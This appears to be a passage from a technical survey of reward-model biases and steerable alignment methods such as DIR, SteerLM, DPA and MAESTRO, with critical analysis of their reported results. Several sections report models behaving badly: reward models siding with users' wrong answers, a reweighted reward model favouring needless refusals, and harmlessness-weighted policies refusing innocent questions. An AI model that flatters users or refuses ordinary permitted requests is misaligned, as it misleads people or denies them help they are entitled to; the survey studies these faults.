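One response is to name the unwanted attributes and train the reward model to ignore each of them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a method for this called DIR (debiasing via information optimization for reward models). It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only if the two are independent, so unlike a correlation it also registers curved relationships. DIR's objective is to maximise

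$$I(\text{preference};\; x, y, \bar y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\; b)$$

where the preference is the model's prediction of which response, $y$ or $\bar y$, is better, and $b$ is the attribute to ignore.

Neither quantity can be computed exactly, so Li and colleagues replace each with a bound. Minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term, so that part of training stays the same. For the second term they use the fact that the prediction depends only on the network's last hidden features, $H$. Processing cannot add information, so the prediction can't reveal more about $b$ than $H$ does. A small classifier $q_\psi$ learns to guess $b$ from $H$, and over a batch of $B$ pairs the estimate is

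$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q_\psi(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q_\psi(b_j \mid H_i)\Big]$$

The first logarithm is high when the classifier gives the pair's true label a high probability. The second is the average of that logarithm over labels from the whole batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 1.10. If it always gives 0.5, the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda \hat I$. The paper's formula has a minus sign in front of the estimate, which must be a mistake, since minimising that formula would strengthen the link. The estimate is reliable only if the classifier is good, because a weak classifier would give a low estimate even if much of the information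 remained.

Li and colleagues could have used a token count as $b$ for length, but they found exact counts very hard to predict from a compressed representation. They instead use a single bit for whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and the classifier takes as input the difference between the two responses' features. One advantage they don't discuss is that both responses answer the same prompt, so the network can't satisfy the constraint by shifting scores between prompts, as it could with ODIN's batch correlation.

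Recording only a single bit, which response is longer, also loses much of the generality of mutual information. In the second section's example with five responses, the score rose with length and then fell symmetrically. Across all pairs of these responses, the longer one scores higher exactly as often as it scores lower, and by the same amounts. The score difference therefore carries no information about which response is longer, even though length determines every score.

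Complete success would also overcorrect slightly. If the features contain no information about whether the chosen response is longer, the reward model must be equally accurate on pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one did. But as the second section showed, noisy labels make even an unbiased model's accuracy differ between these groups, so equal accuracy would require some preference for shorter responses.

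### Reading the correlation of 0.468

Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on Skywork's preference data and measured the Pearson correlation between score and length on RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.533 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they tested. Their length experiments also included the product of experts from *Loose lips sink ships*; ALBM, another method designed to reduce length bias; InfoRM, which compresses the whole representation without targeting a particular attribute; and a published Skywork reward model. They cite ODIN but did not test it.

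The fair comparison for the 12% reduction is with 0.533, which was measured on the same responses. ODIN's −0.03 comes from a different test, which used ordinary OpenAssistant conversations. RM-Bench contains both concise and detailed versions of each answer, so its lengths vary widely, and that raises the correlation even if the reward model treats length no differently. Suppose a score is $0.5L$ plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.45 on a test set where $L$ has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.24 on one where it has half that. Both tests also pool responses to different prompts, and RM-Bench mixes chat, code, mathematics and safety, where scores and lengths can differ for reasons unrelated to bias.

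Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced accuracy on the easy ones from 88.9% to 74.9%. Li and colleagues kept $\lambda = 1$ because the stronger setting lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

They trained policies only with the length-corrected reward models. The policy trained with PPO from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 679 tokens per answer on the ArenaHard benchmark, against 754 for the baseline, and a judge model preferred its answers to the baseline's in 54.3% of comparisons. Its average score over nine standard benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, but three-quarters of that gain came from a 23-point rise on the TriviaQA quiz. Its score on Race, a reading-comprehension test, fell by 4.5 points. They did not measure whether these policies became more sycophantic or used more formatting.

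### Sycophancy, format and two biases together

For the other two attributes, Li and colleagues planted the bias themselves. In the format test, they added pairs that favoured bold text or lists for no good reason, which made up about 2% of the total. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the planted pairs did about as well, at 49.0% and 52.5%, but accuracy on RewardBench was lower.

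To test for sycophancy, the researchers put the sentence "Yes, you are right." in front of some responses in HelpSteer3, the preference dataset that followed HelpSteer2. In one setting, 40% of the examples had the sentence, and it was on the chosen response 70% of the time. When the test put the sentence on the rejected response instead, the ordinary model was right 82.6% of the time and DIR 88.6%. A fixed sentence is much easier to detect than the many ways of agreeing with someone, so this result may not carry over to sycophancy in general.

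The most relevant experiment uses two classifiers at once, one for length and one for the planted sentence.

| Reward model | Length correlation, 40% planted | Sycophancy test, 40% planted | Length correlation, 80% planted | Sycophancy test, 80% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.481 | 82.6% | 0.467 | 79.7% |
| DIR, length only | 0.424 | – | 0.408 | – |
| DIR, sycophancy only | – | 88.6% | – | 86.2% |
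| DIR, both | 0.445 | 84.4% | 0.424 | 85.1% |

Correcting both biases together improved both measures, but each improved less than when its bias was corrected alone. In the 40% setting, the joint model kept 63% of the single correction's reduction in length correlation, but only 30% of the single correction's gain on the sycophancy test. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off. The joint model had the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench in both settings, 70.0% and 68.9%. Because of the empty cells, these results don't show whether correcting length bias alone made the model more or less sycophantic, which is this section's question.

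### Reweighting the training pairs

DIR has to be told which attribute to ignore. *Patterning in Practice* describes a method that starts from a benchmark instead and asks which training pairs are responsible for the reward model's behaviour on it. The answer is a table of susceptibilities, one for each combination of a training pair and a benchmark split. To compute them, the researchers:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, in this case Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs.
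2. Take many samples of slightly different network weights around the trained ones, using noisy gradient steps that keep the training loss low.
3. Record, for each sample, the loss $\ell_j$ on every training pair and the loss $\phi_i$ on every benchmark split.
4. Calculate the covariance over the samples,

$$\hat\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L_n)$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss. If the loss on a pair and the loss on a split rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split, and the susceptibility is negative.

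The researchers then specify the change they want. Their main target is $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ for RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons, which asks for a higher loss on the easy ones and a lower loss on the others. Inverting the table gives each training pair a new weight,

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest set of weight changes that should produce the target, and $\alpha$ sets their strength. About 5% of pairs get a negative weight. For these, the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute size. Finally, they train the reward model again from the start. At the strength they use, the changes are far too large for the linear approximation behind the formula, so the success of the method is an experimental finding.

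Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on the easy ones fell by 14.0:

| | Ordinary | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

This is what should happen if the model lost its preference for rich style and nothing else changed. Its accuracy on responses of equal style fell slightly, so it did not get better at judging content. RM-Bench also supplied the target, so it is not an independent test. RewardBench 2 is a weak check too, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

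To see what the method removed, the researchers correlated each pair's weight with how much more of each surface feature the chosen response had. The strongest correlations were −0.228 for word count and −0.131 for the number of paragraphs. Numbered lists, bullet points and headings had correlations of −0.06 to −0.08, but these nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. The reweighting therefore reduces the influence of length but has little separate effect on formatting, although RM-Bench varies both. Its effects still differ from those of reweighting by length alone, which, at the same strength, made the model more accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 much more.

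Removing length bias also changed other attributes. Part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a proper answer over a needless refusal. On the easy version, accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen response was a full answer and the rejected one was a refusal less than half as long. Such pairs teach a reward model not to reward refusals, but they also favour length, and their average weight had fallen to 0.27. More than a quarter had negative weights, so retraining on those pairs taught the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on hard comparisons. Using a target with a separate entry for each subject area avoided nearly all of the drop, but gained only 10.2 points on the hard comparisons and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench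 2.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The resulting weights can be reused, but the gain varies by model. They raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 on the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, needs no retraining, and its largest gain in its main configuration was 10.3 points. The researchers do not report training a policy with a reweighted reward model, so it is unknown how the new preference for refusals would affect a chatbot.

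### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Training data can also make the unwanted attribute visibly irrelevant. A developer writes two versions of a response that differ in length but not in content, and labels them a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a tie counts as half a win for each side, so a score difference of $d$ costs

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d) \;\approx\; \log 2 + \frac{d^2}{8}$$

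for small $d$. The cost is lowest when the scores are equal. If the reward is a sum of a quality term and $\beta L$, both versions have the same quality and the penalty falls on $\beta$ alone. Ordinary pairs can't do this, because quality and length usually differ together. *Patterning in Practice* cites a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a log-linear model, adding such ties reduces a reward's dependence on spurious features without harming what it learns about real ones.

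A pair of responses protects only against bias in attributes that differ between them. Labeling long and short versions as ties does not correct a preference for exclamation marks unless the rewriting also changes those. If the shorter version has lost a relevant fact, the tie teaches the reward model to give that fact no value. Crome, a 2025 method, generates synthetic counterfactual pairs and aims to do so without naming the spurious attribute in advance. *Patterning in Practice* notes that its evaluation did not include RM-Bench, so its results can't be compared directly with those above.

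Response-conditioned training uses comparisons in which the prompt changes but the response stays the same, so general length bias cannot decide the outcome. For example, a 300-word answer should score higher after a request for at most 400 words than after a request for at most 100. These comparisons teach the reward model to treat length as something a user can ask for.

Some indirect evidence suggests that purpose-built pairs work. The Skywork data includes pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset made to counter style bias. In every RM-Bench subject except code, these pairs' susceptibilities were in the desired direction, towards a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on hard ones, and the reweighting increased the pairs' influence.

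### Two ways to edit a finished reward model

Retraining is unnecessary if the bias can be removed from an existing model's activations. Shinoda and colleagues do this with CIRM, which targets five features: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that a response has in common with the prompt. On 500 RewardBench examples, they correlate every neuron's activity with each feature and select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace these neurons' activations with their median values, so that the activations are the same for every response. They searched over settings to choose how many neurons to replace, and settled on 1.7% in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

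Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy falls on pairs where the longer response is better. For FsfairX, this is because CIRM hardly changed the model. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 95.1% when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. After CIRM, it was 95.3% and 78.0%, and the gap stayed at 17.2 points. Local regression cut the gap to 7.5 points. On RM-Bench, FsfairX got slightly worse on hard comparisons and slightly better on easy ones.

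The effect on GRM was more noticeable. It chose the longer response in 51.7% of pairs, down from 54.9%, and the one with more exclamation marks in 61.9%, down from 67.6%. The shares for bold text and word overlap barely changed, although CIRM targets both. Policies trained on the edited GRM wrote answers only 2% shorter than those trained on the original and used no more exclamation marks. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 4.4 points for Llama 3 8B and by 0.4 for Gemma 2 9B. It also rose by about 2 points for the policies trained with FsfairX, whose choices had become no less biased, so some of these gains may have come from something other than debiasing.

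*One Bias After Another* introduces mechanistic reward shaping, which edits the last layer and finds what to remove by comparing matched answers. To get a direction for length, the researchers took correct answers to school mathematics problems, had a language model write wordier versions, and subtracted the average features $\mathbf{h}$ of the originals from those of the wordy versions. Scaled to unit length, this difference is the probe $\mathbf{p}$. They then remove the component along it from every response's features:

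$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With a linear reward head $W$, the score falls by $(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})(W\mathbf{p})$. The factor $W\mathbf{p}$ is positive if the reward model favours wordiness and negative if it penalises it, so the same formula corrects a bias in either direction. The correction also makes the average score difference between wordy and concise versions exactly zero on the examples that defined the probe. This comparison is close to the matched-padding test recommended in the previous section. CIRM has no comparable guarantee because it selects neurons by correlation over ordinary responses, where length and quality vary together.

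On RewardBench 2, the probe lowered the DeBERTa model's rank correlation with length from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305 for one Skywork model, as it should, because that model had penalised wordy answers and the correction removed the penalty. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.8 points. The researchers also tried best-of-64 selection, with length probes made from separate prompts. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the within-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 over five reward models, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of them. The method beat post-hoc calibration on both measures. The researchers tested it only on finished responses and did not train a policy.

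### Biases that current reward models still have

The same paper audits five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older DeBERTa model. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Developers trained the newer four on data chosen to avoid length bias, so these models are a good test of whether other biases remain.

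All five models penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and they scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged. Removing an uncertainty probe reduced both problems. The models also favoured certain positions in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28%, and a probe reduced these differences for three of the models.

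Removing a bias with probes can also remove useful information. The researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence when the answer was right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preference for confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model. For another, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, because that model's preference for confident answers already followed correctness fairly well.

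Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that a reward model got right and added a suggested answer from the user. The table shows how often the model then preferred the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
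| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |

DeBERTa abandoned the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user had endorsed that answer, so some of its errors come from the change in the prompt and not from deference. The Allen Institute's model fits the usual idea of sycophancy better, since it nearly always sided with users who were right and sided with users who were wrong more than half the time. A probe for agreement could not make the model side less with wrong users without also making it side less with right ones or causing other problems. In these models, agreeing with the user and recognising a correct answer seem to lie along overlapping directions.

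The audit also found a weak preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how typical each response was of one model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers don't expect a single probe to fix this, because a model's style is mixed up with its content and varies with the prompt.

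## What happens when verbosity becomes an explicit direction?

The corrections in the last three sections set, before anyone uses the model, how much length should count. The other aim from the first section is to let users make that choice in the prompt. They can give a target score, a set of weights or a word limit, and each can fail in a different way.

### Target scores

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, write target scores into the prompt and use only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

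1. Train a language model to predict the ratings of a response. The ratings come from OpenAssistant, and Dong and colleagues convert seven of them, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, to whole numbers from 0 to 9.
2. Use this model to rate the responses in other datasets.
3. Fine-tune a second model to write each response $y$ given its prompt $x$ and its ratings $a$, by minimising $-\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, a, y_{<t})$.
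4. Sample new responses at a requested quality of 9, rate them with the first model, and fine-tune again on the responses and their predicted ratings.

The last step corrects some of the second model's misses. If a response written for a quality of 9 scores only 6, it goes into the next round with the label 6.

*HelpSteer* introduced verbosity, which was not one of the seven attributes. For that paper, Wang and colleagues retrained SteerLM to get the verbosity dial described in the first section.

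A SteerLM user can enter any combination of scores, including some that no response could have. In *Arithmetic Control*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Because it is hard or impossible to summarise the play helpfully in so few words, SteerLM may respond unpredictably.

Entanglement widens such gaps. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity follow a joint normal distribution. If they are independent, about one response in 40 is more than one standard deviation above average in helpfulness and more than one below average in verbosity. If their correlation is 0.6, only about one in 580 is. A model that learns from existing responses therefore has very few examples of the concise, helpful responses that someone using a verbosity control probably wants.

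An odd target does not always ruin a response, though. In their own evaluation, Dong and colleagues requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else, including creativity, on all 80 test prompts. Some of those prompts were role-plays, and a good role-play probably needs some creativity. GPT-4 still gave their larger model 104% of the total score it gave ChatGPT 3.5, the comparison model.

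Reachable targets have a problem too. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues point out that the original training does not explicitly make responses match the requested scores. Their SteerLM 2.0 adds a step that does, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y)$$

The second factor, which comes from the rating model, is the probability that response $y$ would receive the ratings $a$. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and uses a KL loss to move the policy towards this distribution. That should help when some of the samples fit the request, but if none do, the reweighting can only favour the ones that come closest.

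SteerLM did badly in one outside comparison. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted away from the fine-tuned starting model and reached a very large perplexity, meaning its text had become improbable. Because this version obtained its ratings and training responses differently, the result may not apply to the original SteerLM. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses SteerLM-style attribute lists as a baseline.

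### Weights instead of targets

Directional preference alignment (DPA), the method in *Arithmetic Control*, avoids unreachable targets by asking for a trade-off. The user supplies a preference direction $v = (v_1, v_2)$, a vector of length 1 whose parts are the weights on helpfulness and verbosity. The reward for a response is the weighted sum of its two scores:

$$R(x, v, y) = v \cdot r(x,y) = v_1\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + v_2\,r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)$$

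Wang and colleagues trained the system as follows:

1. They built a reward model from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by adding a regression layer with ten outputs. Five predict HelpSteer's ratings and five predict UltraFeedback's, all on a scale of 0 to 100. The helpfulness score is the average of four UltraFeedback outputs (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), and the verbosity score is HelpSteer's.
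2. For each prompt they drew five directions at random, wrote each into the system prompt, and sampled 16 responses to it from the current policy.
3. They kept the response with the highest $v \cdot r$ and rejected the other 15.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the kept responses, each with its prompt and direction. About 15% of the training data consisted of original UltraFeedback responses, to limit forgetting.

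Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, alternating between two halves of the UltraFeedback prompts so that the policy never sampled responses to prompts it had just trained on. No policy could follow a direction yet in the first round, so they trained a SteerLM model for it and drew 80 responses per prompt at various target scores.

The selection step is easiest to see with two responses:

| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward at $v = (1, 0)$ | Reward at $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ |
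|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 70 | 80 | 70 | 56 − 48 = 8 |
| Response B | 60 | 40 | 60 | 48 − 24 = 24 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets response A, and one who also wants brevity gets response B. If we write $v$ as an angle, with $(1,0)$ at 0 degrees and negative angles for negative weights on verbosity, the choice changes at about −14 degrees. With SteerLM, a user could request a helpfulness of 70 and a verbosity of 40, which neither response has, but every direction has a best response among those available. However, the user no longer chooses a level of verbosity, so the same direction can produce a paragraph for one prompt and a page for another.

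Wang and colleagues drew training angles uniformly from 0 to −45 degrees. They left out positive weights on verbosity because it correlates with helpfulness, so maximising helpfulness already tends to make responses more verbose.

### Two scorers, two results

For the first test, Wang and colleagues used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ten directions, and scored the responses with DPA's own reward model. (Their text gives the last direction a positive weight on verbosity, which seems to be a sign error, since training never used a positive verbosity weight.) From the first round on, DPA's Pareto front lay above the results for SteerLM, the starting model and Zephyr, a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO from that same starting point. Each round's front also lay above the previous round's.

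This shows that the selection and fine-tuning worked, but DPA had an advantage because it had trained for four rounds to raise these same scores, whereas Zephyr had trained on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. The test may also have put SteerLM at a disadvantage. For each of five verbosity levels, Wang and colleagues requested the highest helpfulness score found at that level in UltraFeedback, and a score that is achievable for one prompt may not be achievable for most others.

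The second test was AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. DPA again beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo score responses differently, so a close fit to one doesn't guarantee success with the other. The judge's length bias could also have hurt DPA, because a policy that writes tersely on request loses any credit the judge gives for length. The AlpacaEval result is the better guide to quality, and it suggests that control over verbosity sacrificed little quality, but it doesn't confirm DPA's clear lead over DPO in the first test.

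Both tests measure only the two weighted scores. The reward model also predicts correctness, coherence and complexity, so Wang and colleagues could have checked with very little extra work whether a request for brevity changed those scores. The helpfulness average could also hide changes, since a gain in instruction-following can offset a loss of truthfulness.

### A named axis can still be entangled

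The direction $(1, 0)$ rewards helpfulness and gives verbosity no weight. Verbosity can still change, and it will increase if more helpful responses tend to be wordier.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the helpfulness and verbosity scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. The covariance between the reward and verbosity is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v \cdot r,\; r_{\text{verb}}) = 0.6\,v_1 + v_2$$

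This is zero when $v_2 = -0.6\,v_1$, and scaling the vector to length 1 gives $v = (0.857, -0.514)$, an angle of −31 degrees. A user who wants to keep verbosity unchanged therefore has to ask for less of it. The table shows how far each attribute moves, in standard deviations, if the scores are jointly normal and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.5, as in the second section's comparison.

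| Direction | Angle | Change in helpfulness | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0° | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| $(0.966, -0.259)$ | −15° | +0.97 | +0.38 |
| $(0.857, -0.514)$ | −31° | +0.80 | 0 |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | −37° | +0.68 | −0.18 |
| $(0.707, -0.707)$ | −45° | +0.45 | −0.45 |

In this example, more than two-thirds of DPA's training range still makes responses more verbose. The effect of changing the angle also varies across the range. The first 15 degrees reduce the growth in verbosity by 0.22 and lower helpfulness by only 0.03, while the last 14 cut verbosity by a further 0.45 and lower helpfulness by 0.35.

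The neutral angle depends on the correlation between the scores and on how widely they spread. With the correlation of 0.26 that human raters produced in HelpSteer, it would be about −15 degrees. For the standard deviations of 10 and 8 in the worked example for ArmoRM, the neutral direction happens to be exactly $(0.8, -0.6)$. The same vector can therefore shorten responses under one reward model and leave their length unchanged under another. Even with a single reward model, the correlation can differ between prompts, so no one angle is neutral for all of them.

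Whether the growth of 0.60 at $(1, 0)$ counts as leakage depends on what the user meant by the vector. If the user meant how much each attribute matters, the policy has done what the user asked. If the user meant the direction in which the response should move, the result is far from that direction. Under Chang and colleagues' measure from the second section, a movement of $(1.00, 0.60)$ for a request of $(1, 0)$ has an orthogonality score of 0.51. Anyone who applies that measure to DPA first has to decide which meaning the vector has.

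A developer could relabel the control so that the setting $(1, 0)$ produces the neutral direction. That would spare users the arithmetic, but the policy would still have the same set of possible outcomes, and keeping verbosity constant would still lower helpfulness by 0.20.

### Directions outside the training range

A user who wants an unusually full answer would request a positive weight on verbosity, which DPA never saw in training. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, tested the released DPA model at eight such angles, from +10 to +45 degrees. They expected it to do worse there and proposed a remedy that needs no retraining, robust preference selection (RPS):

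1. Choose five directions within 30 degrees of the requested one.
2. Generate one response for each.
3. Score all five responses with the requested direction, using DPA's reward model, and keep the best.

The baseline generates five responses from the requested direction itself and picks the best in the same way, so both methods use about the same amount of compute. The table shows how often judges preferred the RPS response.

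| Judge | Prompts | +10° | +45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | UltraFeedback | 55.1% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | HelpSteer | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | HelpSteer2 | 54.9% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UltraFeedback | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HelpSteer | 54.9% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HelpSteer2 | 50.7% | 60.9% |

Human raters on HelpSteer2 had almost no preference at +20 degrees (50.6%) but chose RPS in 72.1% of cases at +45. Mao and colleagues conclude that DPA gets worse as requests move away from its training range, and that RPS helps because the model has learned the neighbouring directions better. They also say that the results from Claude closely track those from GPT-4o mini, but this overstates the agreement, since the advantage on HelpSteer shrank at the widest angles.

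The explanation also has trouble at +45 degrees, because every direction within 30 degrees of it is at +15 or above, so none of the neighbours lies in the range DPA trained on. Mao and colleagues also tried RPS on an ordinary instruction-tuned Mistral model that had never trained on directions, and it had its largest win rate there, 94.3% at +45 degrees on HelpSteer2. Variety could explain some of this, since five different requests probably produce a wider range of responses than one request repeated five times, which gives the selection step more to choose from.

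The win rates therefore support RPS as a way to get better responses, but they are weak evidence of how DPA itself behaves beyond 0 degrees. A better test would report DPA's helpfulness and verbosity scores at each angle and measure whatever else changed.

RPS might also work less well for users who want brevity. It relies on nearby directions ranking responses in much the same way, which Mao and colleagues checked for rotations of 5 and 10 degrees. In the example where helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.6, the rewards at +15 and +45 degrees correlate at 0.96, but those at −15 and −45 degrees correlate at only 0.65. Because of the correlation between the two attributes, rewarding both gives similar rankings whatever the exact weights, but when one weight is negative, a small rotation can change which response scores higher.

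### MAESTRO and the attributes without a weight

DPA drew its training directions uniformly from a fixed range. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) argue in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that any fixed choice under-trains some trade-offs, and that developers can't know beforehand which ones. They also cite a 1997 finding that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front, much as in the table of angles above.

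Their method, MAESTRO, also writes the weights into the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so a request for less verbosity would need a separate reward for brevity. During training, the weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such sets of weights, with one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. Each round has two parts. The first updates the parameters:

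$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta\, \hat g_i}$$

Here $\hat g_i$ estimates how much the average weighted reward would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and $\eta$ is the step size. The update therefore shifts the distribution towards the weightings on which the current policy performs worst. The second part trains the policy with PPO on weights drawn from the new distribution.

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Meta's Llama 2 7B with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and with another pair of rewards for summaries. They report four measures:

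- Hypervolume is the size of the region that the Pareto front encloses, measured from a fixed reference point.
- The inner product is the average weighted reward over all the weightings tested.
- The minimum scalarised return is the weighted reward at the worst-served weighting.
- The preference gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served weightings.

MAESTRO did well on these four measures. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful prompts, its reward at the worst-served weighting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method. But the measures use only the rewards that have a weight. If responses doubled in length and those rewards stayed the same, none of the four would change. Lee and colleagues' main comparisons therefore don't measure leakage into other attributes, including length.

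According to their additional material, the humour reward comes from a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. The system prompt also describes humour as brief and helpfulness as thorough and detailed. A user who moves weight from helpfulness to humour is probably also asking for a shorter answer without mentioning length, because verbosity is part of both axes and has no axis of its own.

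Before any multi-objective training, harmlessness and helpfulness scores on responses from the fine-tuned starting model had rank correlations of about −0.65. Humour and helpfulness scores had rank correlations of −0.43 and −0.35 on two datasets. These axes are entangled like helpfulness and verbosity, but their correlations are negative rather than positive. By the reasoning behind the table of angles, putting all the weight on harmlessness would lower helpfulness by roughly 0.65 standard deviations for each standard deviation of harmlessness gained.

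Rescoring the responses with reward models not used in training revealed the clearest case of unwanted change. On Anthropic's conversations, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model had rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them, and this affected every method compared. MAESTRO still kept its lead under the new scorers. Rewards-in-Context, which conditions on target values much as SteerLM does, fell far behind, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the particular reward models rather than the qualities they were meant to measure. DPA's first test could not have revealed either problem because it used DPA's own reward model for scoring.

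Leakage can also be low because a control does nothing. With one pair of rewards for summaries, MAESTRO's policy gave nearly identical responses at every weighting. The two reward models were almost independent, with a rank correlation of −0.19, and Lee and colleagues take this to mean that there was little trade-off between them. But near-independence alone would not make the responses identical. In the normal example with zero correlation, the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ still produce different policies, each raising its own attribute by one standard deviation and leaving the other unchanged.

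### Word limits

Verbosity is a matter of judgement, but a word limit can be checked by counting. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, therefore puts a maximum word count in the prompt. Its method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), turns ordinary preference pairs into pairs with length limits, then trains on both kinds with DPO.

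Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has 200 words and the rejected one 100. LIFT makes two new pairs:

- With a limit of 210 words, both responses comply, and the 200-word response remains the chosen one.
- With a limit drawn at random between 100 and 200 words, say 150, the longer response breaks the limit. The 100-word response becomes the chosen one.

As in response-conditioned training, a general length bias can't satisfy both pairs, because the same two texts now appear in opposite preference orders. If the original chosen response was the shorter one, it stays chosen in both new pairs.

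The researchers took 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, dropped 223 whose lengths differed by fewer than ten words, and made 5,954 new pairs from the rest. They report 1,083 reversed pairs, but that is the number of original pairs in which the shorter response had won. Their construction should produce 1,894 reversals.

The test used 802 AlpacaEval prompts with added length limits. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time, and responses were judged against that same answer. A response over the limit lost automatically. The table compares LIFT with plain DPO and with R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length in general. The fourth column divides the win rate by the share of responses within the limit.

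| Starting model and training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 216 |
| Llama 2 70B, R-DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% | 178 |
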